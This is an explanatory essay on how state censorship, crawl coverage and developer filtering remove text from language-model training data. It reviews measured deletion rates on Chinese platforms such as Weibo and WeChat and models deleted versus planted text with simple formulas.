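# What Language Models Learn When Text Is Deleted Rather Than Falsified

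## What does it mean for training data to be missing?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Nearly all of its information about the world comes from text that people wrote and its developer collected, mostly from the public web. Governments control part of that text by ordering posts removed and websites blocked, and by publishing a great deal themselves. Waight, Yang and colleagues point out in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that when a state forbids local media to criticize it, the training data may contain less criticism of that state.

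Text can go missing from training data in several ways, each of which leaves different traces. Suppose a shoe factory in a provincial town stops paying wages. Two thousand workers block the ring road for three days, and on the fourth night the police clear them off. Hundreds of residents see this. A year later, somebody asks a language model what happened. The answer depends a good deal on how much of what the residents wrote about it ended up in the model's training data.

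### How a model learns from text

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model takes the tokens so far and gives each possible next token a probability. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "so long and thanks for", after which "all" is likely and "of" is unlikely. Training runs through an enormous amount of text. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next, then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token more probable next time. Jurafsky and Martin compare this process to a game Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and learns the right answer after each mistake.

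A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. If the text contains "the workers blocked the ring road because the factory owed them wages", then making "wages" more probable at that point amounts to learning something about the town. A sentence that is absent from the text causes no adjustment, and no step of the training procedure detects that it should have been there.

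This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining, and the text it uses is called the corpus. Most developers keep their corpus secret, but the Allen Institute for AI does not. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's model down to the individual data source. The model's pretraining corpus holds about 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% of them from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that periodically copies web pages and gives the copies away. Each round of automated copying is called a crawl. The August 2026 crawl ran from the 7th to the 20th and gathered 2.14 billion pages, 0.7 billion of them from addresses new to the archive, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026).

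Common Crawl covers only part of the web. Each month, its crawler takes a sample from the addresses it has discovered. When Allison (2025) asked on the project's mailing list how much of the open web it covers, in *CC as % of the web?*, Rich Skrenta replied for Common Crawl that it was "by no means comprehensive". Jurafsky and Martin therefore overstate its coverage when they call these crawls snapshots of the entire web.

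A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but follows instructions poorly, which post-training addresses. The developer trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, and often on problems with checkable answers. Models usually learn to refuse requests at this stage. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a question about how to embezzle money, where the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one begins to explain fake expense reports. Post-training is a much smaller job than pretraining. For the largest Olmo 3 model, it took about nine days, compared with 47 for pretraining and the stages that directly follow it. If the model has any information about the ring road, it most likely learned it during those 47 days.

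### Where text drops out

The earliest loss happens before any text is written. A worker who watched the police that night posts nothing because she is worried about her job. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) counts this self-censorship among the things that limit what is online for a model to learn from. In *Molly Roberts on Censored*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts tells Chen that fear deters only people who know what they are not supposed to say, so the Chinese government aims it mainly at journalists and others with a large audience. Blocking a website can also discourage people from writing for it, because they lose readers. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) makes this point about Chinese-language Wikipedia. In the factory town, self-censorship may leave nothing in the corpus, or it may leave a safe, oblique post such as "Avoid the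 ring road today," which records the traffic jam but not its cause.

Other residents do write, but the platform blocks their posts before anyone can read them. Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, reviews every edit before publication. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry there on the "June Fourth Movement", the Tiananmen protests of 1989, the site automatically returned an error. On the messaging service WeChat, Roberts told Chen, an image may never arrive if it matches a database of forbidden ones. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes large Chinese platforms as generally moving from deleting posts afterwards to blocking them in advance, with AI tools that scan text, photos and video in real time. A blocked post is missing from the corpus, just as an unwritten one is. But a resident who gets an error message may try again in wording that the filter does not catch, and a few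 roundabout mentions of "the shoe people" might get through.

Other posts appear and are later deleted. In China the censors are typically employees of the social media companies, which take direction from the government and risk penalties if they don't comply. When Roberts began studying them, keywords flagged the posts and staff removed them by hand; much of that is now automatic. Unlike blocking, deletion can leave behind a reply such as "is your brother home yet?" without the post it answered. A crawler that copied the page before the deletion still has the original. Outsiders can measure this kind of loss most directly, by saving posts and checking later which ones are gone, but the resulting deletion rate leaves out whatever people never wrote or never managed to post.

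Editors can also alter a text and leave it up. They might cut the paragraph about the police from the local paper's report on the protest. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt use "sanitized content" for what remains after alteration, deletion and self-censorship together. The term is useful because a sanitized text can look complete.

A post may survive all of this and still never reach a crawler, usually for reasons unrelated to politics. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler visits pages that seldom change less and less often, which leaves more capacity for new pages but makes it hard to judge how complete the archive is. Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh, replying to Allison in the same thread as Skrenta, added that the crawler saves only a page's first response, while many pages now need dozens of further requests to load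 fully. The crawler would therefore miss a comment thread that loads late. Site owners can also tell crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a small file of instructions for automated visitors. About 492,000 sites mention Common Crawl's crawler in theirs, nearly always to block it, and since July 2025 the web infrastructure company Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on new domains, Search Engine Journal reports. The town's community forum might be missing from the corpus because nobody changed Cloudflare's default setting.

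That sort of loss removes posts about the protest along with posts about recipes and second-hand bicycles. A censor removes posts selectively, so whether a post about the town survives depends on what it says. Statisticians call this "missing not at random". Crawling doesn't sample evenly either (Skrenta conceded that Common Crawl would like better coverage of some languages), but it doesn't single out posts about the ring road.

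Developers discard most of what the crawler collects. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam and adult sites, length, odd symbols, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, or roughly one in 26 of the original documents. Olmo 3 keeps only English, so if the townspeople write in another language, the language filter removes all their posts. The repetition filter could remove a post that repeats one slogan forty times. Among nearly identical pages, the developers kept the one with the latest crawl date. If the local paper trimmed a sentence about the police between two crawls, the trimmed version would probably stay, though no one at the Allen Institute set out to favour it. Many developers also filter for safety, using classifiers that detect toxic language. These often flag harmless text by mistake,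 for instance in minority dialects, and could easily flag a furious post about the police.

Only some of these losses are deletion in the strict sense of removing text that somebody wrote, so that a model never trains on it. Deletion includes blocking a post, a platform taking one down, and a developer filtering out a page. The worker who kept quiet and the crawler that never came did not delete anything. A corpus has a gap when deletion leaves it with much less text on a subject than people wrote. Widespread silence can leave a model just as uninformed, but it doesn't create a gap because there was never any text to remove.

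### Learned but withheld

Suppose instead that every post got through, and that the model learned about the wages, the road and the police. Its developer can still train it to decline questions on the subject, or put a filter between the model and the user that stops the answer. This is suppression: the model has learned something and withholds it. (Carnegie uses the same word for platforms that block posts in advance, which is a different matter.)

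*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes "hard censorship", an explicit refusal to discuss a topic, from "soft censorship", the silent omission of a viewpoint. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) adds vague answers and missing key terms to the signs of suppression. It also examines the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. If the reasoning mentions the police and the answer does not, the model evidently had something to withhold. The first paper also counts selecting training data as a way to censor a model, but that belongs with deletion, since a model cannot withhold what it never learned.

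A model trained on every post and a model trained on none could both answer "I have no information about a protest there," so a person asking about the town may be unable to tell suppression from a gap in the training data. Suppression requires a decision by whoever builds or runs the model. Ahmed and colleagues note that models need official approval before they can be legally available in mainland China, and that many Chinese-built models refuse questions on topics such as Tiananmen. But a developer on another continent, under no pressure from the town's government and with no opinion on the protest, can inherit a gap by downloading a crawl, without deciding to leave anything out.

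### Text that someone adds

Governments also use insertion, which means adding text, true or false, to shift what readers or models take from the whole. Roberts calls one form of it flooding, and described it to Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction* as censorship through distraction. People or bots fill a platform with posts that draw attention away from current events. The posts can be true. In the factory town, several hundred accounts might praise a lantern festival that really took place that week. Meanwhile, the state news agency might report that management and workers have settled their differences through mediation, and fifty outlets might reprint the story.

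In practice, censorship and propaganda usually come together. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a state's "twin powers" to flood training data with its own content and to remove content critical of it. A single rule can do both. According to Yang and Roberts, Baidu Baike accepts only government media as sources on sensitive subjects, which keeps other accounts out and brings the official one in. In a later essay, *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), they treat censorship and propaganda as joint causes of more uniform data.

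This makes the effects hard to separate. Say that residents wrote 300 posts about the protest which would otherwise have reached the corpus, and that deletion spares only five stray replies. Leaving the lantern festival aside, there are four possible corpora:

| | No official story | Official story in fifty outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Posts left alone | 300 posts | 300 posts, 50 copies of the story |
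| Posts deleted | 5 stray replies | 5 stray replies, 50 copies of the story |

With all the posts intact, the official story makes up one text in seven. Deleting 295 of them raises its share to ten in eleven without adding any text. A model trained on the bottom-right corpus will probably report that mediation settled the dispute. Comparing it with models trained on the other three corpora would show whether the fifty copies or the deletions were responsible, but a real town has only one corpus.

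So researchers have to separate the two influences by other means. It would help to know how much platforms delete, and which posts. Researchers could also work out whether a corpus with deletions misleads a model, as a planted story does, or only leaves it unsure, and then look for signs of either in the models people use. They can also build the bottom-left corpus on purpose, by removing a subject from the training data and adding nothing in its place. They could then test how a model trained on it answers questions about the subject, and whether anyone can tell its ignorance from another model's unwillingness to discuss it. A person who came across the five stray replies would suspect that something had been there. It is much less obvious whether a model can also detect this, and whether training can get it to tell the person asking.

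## What gets deleted on Chinese platforms, and how much?

Researchers who saved posts from Chinese platforms between 2011 and 2018 and checked them again later found that 1% to 16% had disappeared. The share depended on the platform, the year, whose posts they followed and how soon they first looked. It also varied widely by subject. In the first half of 2011, censors removed about four in five opinionated posts about certain protests and bombings, but only about one in ten about rising food prices.

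### Weibo in 2011

Bamman, O'Connor and Smith (2012), in *Censorship and deletion practices in Chinese social media*, made the first large-scale attempt to measure deletion on Chinese social media. They collected 56 million messages from Sina Weibo, a microblogging service similar to Twitter, and later checked whether 1,308,430 of them were still online. Of these, 212,583 (16.25%) had disappeared. About 53% of messages from Tibet and the neighbouring province of Qinghai were gone, compared with about 12% of those from the east of the country, so the surviving messages underrepresented what people in Tibet and Qinghai had posted.

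Messages also disappear because platforms remove spam and people delete their own posts. Bamman and colleagues therefore looked for politically sensitive terms whose messages disappeared much more often than average. If a term appears in 100 messages, about 16 of them should disappear at the average rate. Losing 20 would be unremarkable, but losing 60 would be close to impossible by chance, so something about those messages must make them more likely to be deleted. Rare terms are harder to judge. If a term appears in four messages and three are gone, that could be luck, especially when a researcher tests hundreds of terms.

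Messages naming Jiang Zemin, China's former president, were deleted far more often than average after a rumour spread in early July 2011 that he had died. Of the 83 messages from 6 July that mentioned him, 64 were deleted, as were 29 of the 31 from 7 July. At the average deletion rate, the numbers would have been about 13 and 5. Jiang lived until 2022, so many of the deleted messages were probably wrong. Deleting messages by subject removes false statements along with true ones.

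Rechecking misses posts that were never visible, so Bamman and colleagues also used 11 million Chinese-language messages from Twitter. China blocks Twitter, so the people writing there in Chinese either lived abroad or had found a way around the block, and Chinese censors could not remove what they wrote. If a name suddenly becomes common on Twitter but stays rare on Weibo, something may be suppressing it there. This comparison can point to a gap even if nobody saved the missing posts. But people who find a way to reach a blocked website are probably more interested in politics than the average Weibo user, and would mention a dissident more often even if Weibo deleted nothing. A difference in frequency is therefore a reason to check a term's deletion rate, which can help show whether it is being censored.

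### Protests and food prices

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, studied deletion by topic rather than by word. They downloaded posts from 1,382 blogs and forums, but not microblogs, in the first half of 2011, using software that worked faster than the censors. They collected 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular online video game, and analysed a random sample of 127,283. They then checked each post repeatedly to see whether it had been removed. Removed pages often carried a notice, sometimes with a picture of the internet police's cartoon mascots, Jingjing and Chacha, which made a removal easy to tell from a broken server. On average, censors had removed about 13% of posts.

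The three researchers had sorted their topics beforehand by how politically sensitive they seemed, but this predicted little about deletion. The most sensitive group lost 24% of its posts, the middle group 17% and the least sensitive 16%. (All three exceed 13% because the chosen topics had already attracted public discussion, some of it about protests.) Timing mattered much more. Online discussion of a topic tends to be quiet for weeks and then surge. King and colleagues found 87 such surges and traced each to the event that set it off. They classed an event as having "collective action potential" if it involved a protest or a crowd outside the internet, concerned people who had organized one before, or stirred nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests. The remaining events concerned government policy, other news, pornography or criticism of the censors. Two people who classified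 the events separately agreed on 86 of the 87.

For each burst, they took the share of posts removed during the burst and subtracted the share removed on the same topic at other times. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with collective action potential, minus 1 for policies and minus 4 for news. A surge in posts was therefore not enough to trigger censorship, and people could complain about electricity prices in large numbers. But when migrant workers rioted in the southern town of Zengcheng after security staff clashed with a pregnant woman, censors deleted posts about the riot. Throughout the six months, censors removed pornography and criticism of themselves at a high rate, whether or not there was a burst.

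The best-known finding, by King and colleagues, is that censors deleted posts supporting the state about as often as posts criticizing it on the same topic. Censors removed about 80% of both kinds of post about Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia, and bombings in Fuzhou by a man whose house had been demolished. They removed about 10% of both kinds about the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices. One deleted post condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the compensation the government paid for demolished homes, while a blog post that called the Yulin government, by name, "shameless with greed" stayed up. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodized salt protects against radiation sent people in Zhejiang province rushing to buy it. Posts about the salt were among the most heavily deleted of all, although they had nothing to do with the state.

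The 80% figure comes from three flagrant cases. Censors typically removed 3% to 5% of posts outside the bursts, while an average burst about collective action lost something like 30%. That average includes mild events, such as complaints about ethnic stereotypes in the film *Kung Fu Panda 2*. It also includes posts that only matched the keywords. King and colleagues read the posts that survived these bursts and found that most were not about the event.

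Two thousand workers blocking a ring road in the shoe-factory town would surely count as a flagrant case. If censors removed 13% of the residents' 300 posts, 261 would be left. If they removed 80%, 60 would be left, and a keyword search for the town would also return posts about potholes on the ring road. Censors would probably delete even a post thanking the police for clearing the road, but they might well leave up one calling the mayor a thief, as long as nobody was protesting about it.

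### Posting to see what happens

These findings rest on posts that appeared in public, if only for a few minutes. The researchers could not see posts that a site's filter had blocked before publication, and if the filter blocked mainly criticism, the comparison between critics and supporters would be wrong. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, avoided this problem by submitting their own posts. Between April and July 2013, they submitted 1,200 unique texts through two accounts on each of 100 social media sites, including Weibo. Some texts concerned a current event with collective action potential, such as a protest in the village of Panxu over farmland taken for a golf course. Others concerned a policy or a scandal, such as fines for driving through yellow lights. For each event, assistants wrote some posts supporting the government and some opposing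 it, and the researchers randomly assigned the posts to accounts.

Sixty-six of the 100 sites held at least some posts for review before publishing them. They held 40% of all the researchers' submissions and never published 63% of those, so about a quarter of the submissions never appeared. A study that only revisits published posts would have missed all of these. The proportion was presumably lower for ordinary posts, since the researchers had picked contentious subjects.

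The experiment supported the earlier finding. Writing about a collective action event rather than a policy raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event, while taking the government's side made no clear difference. The automatic filters contributed almost nothing to this effect. They matched keywords poorly and, if anything, held back posts that praised the government slightly more often than posts that attacked it. Human censors then read the held posts, along with many others, and decided which to allow.

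King and colleagues also set up a private social media site inside China. They rented a server and bought standard forum software, and the software company's support staff explained how to censor the site when asked. The site's owner could choose to hold posts by keyword, user, internet address or time of day. Government-run sites tended to review posts before publishing them, probably because an employee who let through a post about a protest could lose their job. Private sites wanted traffic, so they tended to publish first and delete later. Studies of censorship may disagree largely because they looked at different sites.

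### Five to thirty minutes

In *The Velocity of Censorship*, Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013) measured how quickly Weibo posts disappear. They began with 25 users who often wrote about sensitive topics, then added people those users had reposted who had also had posts deleted, for a total of about 3,500 users. From 20 July to 8 September 2012, they requested each user's latest posts once a minute. Nearly 30% of the deletions came between 5 and 30 minutes after posting, and about 90% came within a day. A few came more than a month later. A researcher or crawler that first collects posts a day after they appear will therefore miss most of the ones Weibo deletes.

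Weibo would have needed 1,400 people working at once, or 4,200 across three shifts, to read all 70,000 new posts a minute by hand. Zhu and colleagues concluded that software must do much of the censoring. They also found that users who had lost many posts tended to lose the next one faster, perhaps because moderators watched them more closely or because they wrote about more sensitive things. When a moderator found an offending post, its reposts usually disappeared within minutes of each other. Moderators also seemed to search old posts for particular phrases. For example, 44 posts containing "37 people" disappeared between 3:25 and 3:30 a.m. on 27 July 2012. They came from different users, were two to five days old, and had no picture or parent post in common. The phrase apparently referred to the death toll from a rainstorm that had flooded Beijing.

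A sweep like that can remove a subject from the record some time after people have finished writing about it. Weibo began heavy deletion of posts about a protest in Qidong 71 minutes after the first one appeared in the sample, but took 22 days to do the same for a story about factories in Dalian that processed corpses. Bans can also end, as when Weibo blocked searches for the words "Communist Party" written backwards in April 2011 and allowed them again by October. Zhu and colleagues used such expired bans to find their first 25 users.

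Three-quarters of the deleted posts contained a picture or were reposts of something that did. *Understanding Patterns of Users Who Repost Censored Posts on Weibo* (2021) cites a later finding by Liu and Zhao that multimedia posts are more likely to be deleted than plain text. Language models learn mostly from plain text, which may therefore survive a little better than the overall deletion rates suggest.

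### What a deletion rate counts

Zhu and colleagues found that 12.8% of the posts in their sample were gone. That is close to the 13% from blogs and forums, but the agreement is misleading because the 12.8% includes posts that users deleted themselves. Weibo returned one of two error messages for a missing post. "Permission denied", which appeared for 4.5% of all posts, meant that Weibo had hidden the post, since users could not trigger that message. "Post does not exist", which appeared for 8.3%, usually meant that the author had deleted the post, but it sometimes appeared after censorship as well. So even among users selected because they kept losing posts, Weibo removed somewhere between 4.5% and 12.8% of posts. King and colleagues had less evidence for telling censorship apart from authors' own deletions. One of the notices they took as a sign of censorship read "does not exist, has been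 deleted, or is being investigated", which could cover either.

The same difficulty arises on WeChat, where organizations and individuals can publish articles through public accounts. In *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity*, a report for the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, Ng (2015) followed more than 36,000 of these articles between mid-2014 and March 2015. WeChat had removed 3.97% of them, and their authors had removed another 2.24%. For well over half of the articles WeChat removed, it had suspended the whole account, so it isn't clear that anyone objected to the particular article. Ng compares these figures with the 16.25% and 12.8% from Weibo and calls all of them censorship rates, but the Weibo figures count every missing post, whoever removed it.

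By 2018, a University of Hong Kong project called WeChatscope was revisiting articles from more than 4,000 accounts that covered daily news. *Censored on WeChat* (Wang and Fan, 2019) reports that censorship removed roughly 11,000 of 1.04 million articles. But according to the paper's own breakdown, which is based on the notices WeChat displays, publishers removed 8,092 of these themselves. Only about 3,600 articles, or a third of one percent of the total, were removed because they broke a rule, because readers reported them or because WeChat had blocked the account.

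| | Platform and period | Posts checked | Gone | Removed by the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamman and colleagues | Weibo, 2011 | 1.3 million | 16.25% | unknown |
| King and colleagues | Blogs and forums, 2011 | 127,283 | about 13% | all of it, by assumption |
| Zhu and colleagues | Weibo, selected users, 2012 | 2.38 million | 12.8% | at least 4.5% |
| Ng | WeChat, 2014–15 | over 36,000 | 6.2% | 4.0% |
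| Wang and Fan | WeChat news accounts, 2018 | 1.04 million | 1.1% | 0.3% |

The platforms and people differ from row to row, so the table doesn't show that censorship has declined over time. Zhu and colleagues chose users whom Weibo often censored, while WeChatscope followed accounts that publish news for a living and presumably know the limits. Ng deliberately included some outspoken accounts but found most articles only after someone had shared a link, and so missed the quickest deletions.

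Counting only the platform's own removals is also misleading because, as Wang and Fan point out, people often take down an article after a warning from an employer or a senior colleague. WeChat then reports that the publisher deleted it, which is accurate but omits the warning. The text is missing from a model's training data whoever deleted it, but who deleted it does affect whether the loss is selective, since authors also remove things like last year's holiday schedule, whose loss doesn't matter.

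Some posts never appear at all. Ng found that "six-four", the usual Chinese shorthand for the Tiananmen crackdown of 4 June 1989, occurred in just 14 of 33,934 surviving articles and in one censored article. "Eight-nine", which refers to the year 1989, occurred in 426 surviving articles and 9 censored ones. If WeChat had been deleting articles about "six-four" after publication, many more of them should have turned up among the censored ones. A filter most likely stopped them before anyone could read them. Wang and Fan give the same explanation for why the internment camps in Xinjiang seldom appear in their data.

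In 2012, Weibo censored posts in several ways, which Zhu and colleagues discovered by submitting forbidden words. It rejected some posts openly. It delayed others and attributed the delay to "server data synchronization". One post containing the letters "falun", as in the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, took more than five hours to appear. Other posts appeared as usual on the author's own page but were hidden from everyone else.

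A platform's deletion rate falls when its filter blocks more offending posts before they appear, and when users are too afraid to write them. In August 2013 the police detained a number of well-known Weibo users, and Ng cites an estimate that monthly posts from the site's most prominent accounts fell by about 20% between January and August of that year. A low deletion rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a platform permits more or whether its filter works and its users are careful.

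### Does criticism survive?

If the claim that censors tolerate criticism is right, a model could learn from Chinese social media that local officials take bribes and that people resent the one-child policy, but almost nothing about protests outside the town hall. Otherwise, the corpus loses the complaints too.

Ng's results fit the claim poorly. Words related to corruption were more than six times as common in the articles WeChat removed as in those it left alone. The word for "protest" was only about three times as common, although that understates the effect, because many of the surviving articles concerned protests abroad. Ng also read 150 removed articles, each from a different account. Fourteen were mainly about corruption and eight about police suppression. Dozens contained rumours or speculation, including a story about a five-year-old who got liver cancer from eating instant noodles.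 Few of the topics that WeChatscope listed as the most sensitive of 2018 look like calls to gather in the street. The list includes the trade war with the United States, a vaccine scandal, a film star's taxes and a sexual harassment case at Peking University.

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, found a possible reason for the mismatch in the original data. The Chinese government sometimes invites public comments on draft policies. Many of the posts that King and colleagues had sampled coincided with these campaigns, so the government had asked for some of the criticism that survived. Censors would be expected to leave such criticism alone, so its survival doesn't show how they treat criticism that nobody requested. After reanalysing the data, Gueorguiev and Malesky concluded that the thesis should be stated more conservatively. Shao, in *The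 Dilemma of Criticism*, likewise accepts that the evidence for collective action is strong but argues that collective action cannot explain the full range of what censors remove.

Other studies have looked at tone. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) cites two, from 2019 and 2020, in which negative sentiment was the strongest predictor of censorship. This conflicts with the finding that critics and supporters fared alike. Part of the problem is that posts about a massacre are bound to be more negative than posts about a festival, so a simple comparison confuses tone with subject. *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship* (2020) addresses this by comparing censored and surviving Weibo posts that contain the same sensitive keywords. A program trained on the posts' linguistic features predicted censorship significantly better than non-experts did, so topic alone can't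 determine whether a post is censored. In *Specificity, Conflict, and Focal Point*, Tai and Fu (2020) took a similar approach on WeChat, matching 2,280 censored articles with similar ones that remained. They start from the view that no existing theory fully explains how Chinese censorship works.

The 2014 experiment is still the strongest evidence that criticism was safe, because it randomized which posts went where. But it covers twelve events in the spring and summer of 2013, just before the detentions of that August. Ng's articles come from after the detentions and from a different platform. Ng acknowledges that WeChat may be an exception, that the authorities' instructions may have changed, or that filters may have altered which posts were left to delete. Both sides probably describe their own data correctly, and tolerance of criticism was probably never a fixed rule. The finding that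 posts about protests are removed has held up much better. In the factory town, the post about the blockade is deleted on either account, but whether the post about the thieving mayor survives depends on the year and the website.

### The 2020s

The subjects that platforms censored changed quickly during the pandemic. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a new virus on 30 December 2019, was reprimanded for spreading rumours, and died of the disease in February. As the public began to treat him as a martyr, WeChat blocked references to him, according to Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion II* (2020). When Weibo deletes a post, the comments that people added while reposting it can remain, and they often reveal its subject. *Look behind the Censorship* (2021) used these comments to identify what deleted posts were about. From November 2019 to February 2020, the deleted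 posts were mostly about COVID-19. From September to December 2020, COVID-19 no longer featured, and the subjects included the pop star Wu Yifan and live-streaming.

*Unveiling the Dynamics of Censorship, COVID-19 Regulations, and Protest* (2023) also compares a censored source with an uncensored one, in this case a Chinese-language forum on Reddit. The articles that censors removed in 2022 tended to examine a particular consequence of the COVID-19 rules and argue for a change. The popular Reddit posts focused more on protest and compared the demonstrations at the time with Tiananmen and Hong Kong. This further suggests that censors also remove reasoned complaints about policy, but we can't tell how often without a set of similar articles that survived.

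Official campaigns have also widened. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) reviewed the government's announcements of its yearly internet clean-ups. The clean-ups mainly targeted pornography in 2013. They had added "emotionally manipulative" material by 2020, "historical nihilism" (roughly, accounts of the past that the Party considers disrespectful) in 2021, and fortune-telling in 2022.

*Missing Links* mainly examines search on eight services available in China, including Baidu, Weibo, Microsoft's Bing and the video app Douyin. Because an empty results page may only mean that nothing matched, Citizen Lab devised queries that should always return something. On Bing, for instance, a search for pages containing either "microsoft" or Xi Jinping's name must return results, because so many pages contain "microsoft". If it returns nothing, the name has triggered censorship. Software then cut the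 query down piece by piece to isolate the exact words responsible.

In October 2022 the group tested the names of 18,863 notable people from Wikipedia and found 1,054 that at least one service censored. Some were censored by accident. For example, Weibo restricted searches for the Polish violinist Henryk Wieniawski because his name in Chinese contains the characters for Winnie the Pooh, a popular way of mocking Xi. In February 2023 the group tested half a million keywords from older blacklists and found 60,774 combinations that at least one service censored.

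The services rarely returned nothing when they could show results from approved sources only. On Baidu and Bing these were mostly government sites and state media, and on Weibo and Douyin they were verified accounts. Citizen Lab calls this soft censorship and suggests that platforms like it because users who get some results are less likely to notice the censorship or try a competitor. The unapproved pages stay online, so a crawler that follows links can still copy them into a corpus. But a person searching sees only the official story about mediation, not the residents' posts.

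These counts of rules can mislead, just as deletion rates can. Baidu had 559 soft-censorship rules containing the character for Xi and Bing had one, but Bing's rule covered every query containing that character, so it caught more than Baidu's rules did, including searches for an actress called Xi Xue. The figures for Douyin are incomplete because the app kept detecting and banning the tests. The group continued monitoring, and Citizen Lab's *Li Keqiang* (2023) reports that it again found seven services mixing blocked searches with approved results when the former premier Li Keqiang died that year.

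If platforms block more posts in advance and delete fewer afterwards, the method behind most of these figures will detect less censorship. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) describes monitoring more than 200 official Weibo accounts in real time to save what users wrote before censors deleted it, but even real-time collection cannot save posts that Weibo never displayed. To count those, researchers have to submit posts of their own, as King and colleagues did in 2013, and platforms now check much more about who is posting.

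## How does learning from deleted text differ from learning from planted text?

Deleting text and planting text can leave a corpus with the same balance of opinion, and a model trained on either corpus will learn that balance. But deletion can remove a fact from the corpus, while planting leaves it there among a lot of other text. Deletion also makes a missing record weaker evidence that an event didn't happen, which matters when someone asks a model about an event that its corpus never mentions.

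### Two formulas

Take everything people wrote on some subject and sort it into types, such as posts that blame the police or posts about potholes. Let p(x) be the share of type x in what people wrote, and d(x) the chance that censors delete a document of that type. D is the average of d(x) over all the documents, so it is also the overall share that censors delete. After deletion, the share of type x in the corpus is

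q(x) = p(x)(1 − d(x)) / (1 − D)

The numerator is the share of all original documents that belong to type x and survive. These shares add up to 1 − D, the proportion of documents that survived, so dividing by 1 − D makes them add up to one. If censors delete every type at the same rate, the rate cancels out and q equals p, so the corpus shrinks but keeps its composition.

For insertion, let r(x) be the share of type x in the planted text, and e the planted text's share of the final corpus:

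q(x) = (1 − e)p(x) + e·r(x)

If planted documents make up a fraction e of a corpus, the original documents make up the other 1 − e, in their original proportions. Planting therefore cannot reduce any type of document below 1 − e times its original share, whereas deletion can remove a type entirely. But deletion cannot add a sentence that nobody wrote, so if a thinned corpus contains a false rumour about a protest, somebody posted that rumour.

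During training, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The average penalty over the corpus is lowest when the model's probabilities match q. The calculation doesn't use p, the distribution of what people originally wrote.

### Ten thousand documents

Suppose people wrote 10,000 documents about an event, 8,000 of them critical of the government. Censors delete 90% of the critical documents and leave the 2,000 others alone. That leaves 800 critical documents out of 2,800, or 28.6%. The formula gives the same answer with p = 0.8, d = 0.9 and D = 0.72, since 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.28 is also 28.6%.

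To lower the share of critical documents to 28.6% by planting text, the government would have to add 18,000 uncritical documents. The corpus would then hold 28,000 documents on the event, 64% of them planted, but all 8,000 critical ones would remain.

If a model only had to guess whether a document on the event was critical, its best estimate would be 28.6% in both cases. The average penalty would be about 1.21 for answering 80%, the original figure, compared with 0.60 for matching the corpus. Training would therefore push a model that started with the right figure towards the wrong one.

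Suppose that five of the critical documents, and no others, mention that the police brought dogs. Deletion removes each one with 90% probability, so there is about a 59% chance (0.9^5) that all five disappear and a 33% chance that exactly one survives. Insertion leaves all five in place.

The 59% figure assumes that censors decide on each document separately. But a sweep for a phrase, like Weibo's for "37 people", removes all the matching posts together. If censors make one decision for all the documents that mention the dogs, the detail has a 90% chance of disappearing, whether it appears in five documents or fifty. With separate decisions, a detail in fifty documents would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of disappearing.

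A model can also fail to learn a detail that remains in the corpus. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that how much a model learns can change abruptly with its training data mix, and that the threshold frequency for learning a fact depends on the model's size. If five mentions of the dogs are above the threshold and one is below it, a model may learn nothing about them when only one document survives.

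Insertion barely changes how common a detail is in the whole corpus. Another 18,000 documents would add about 0.0002% to the 9.7 billion that Olmo 3's developers had after removing duplicates, so the dogs would be almost as common in it as before. But they would make up a smaller share of the text about this event, so a model asked what the police did that night would have learned many other ways to continue. Developers can also undo some insertion by filtering, but filtering can't restore a deleted post. Removing near-identical pages would reduce 18,000 copies of one press release to a single copy, so a government has to pay for varied text.

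The loss can grow when developers train new models on text that older models wrote. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) warns that a model's output may omit what its training data lacks, and that retraining on AI-generated text risks making the omission permanent. In an extreme case, a model matches its corpus perfectly and writes the entire next corpus, at the same size. If one of the 2,800 surviving documents mentions the dogs, there is a 37% chance that none of the next 2,800 will. If five of 28,000 documents mention them, as under insertion, the chance that none of the next 28,000 will is under 1%.

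### One corpus, several histories

A developer who finds 800 critical documents and 2,000 others cannot work backwards to what people wrote. At least four histories fit:

| What happened | Critical documents people wrote | Other documents people wrote | Critical share of what people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interfered | 800 | 2,000 | 28.6% |
| Censors deleted half of the critical documents | 1,600 | 2,000 | 44.4% |
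| Censors deleted 90% of the critical documents | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
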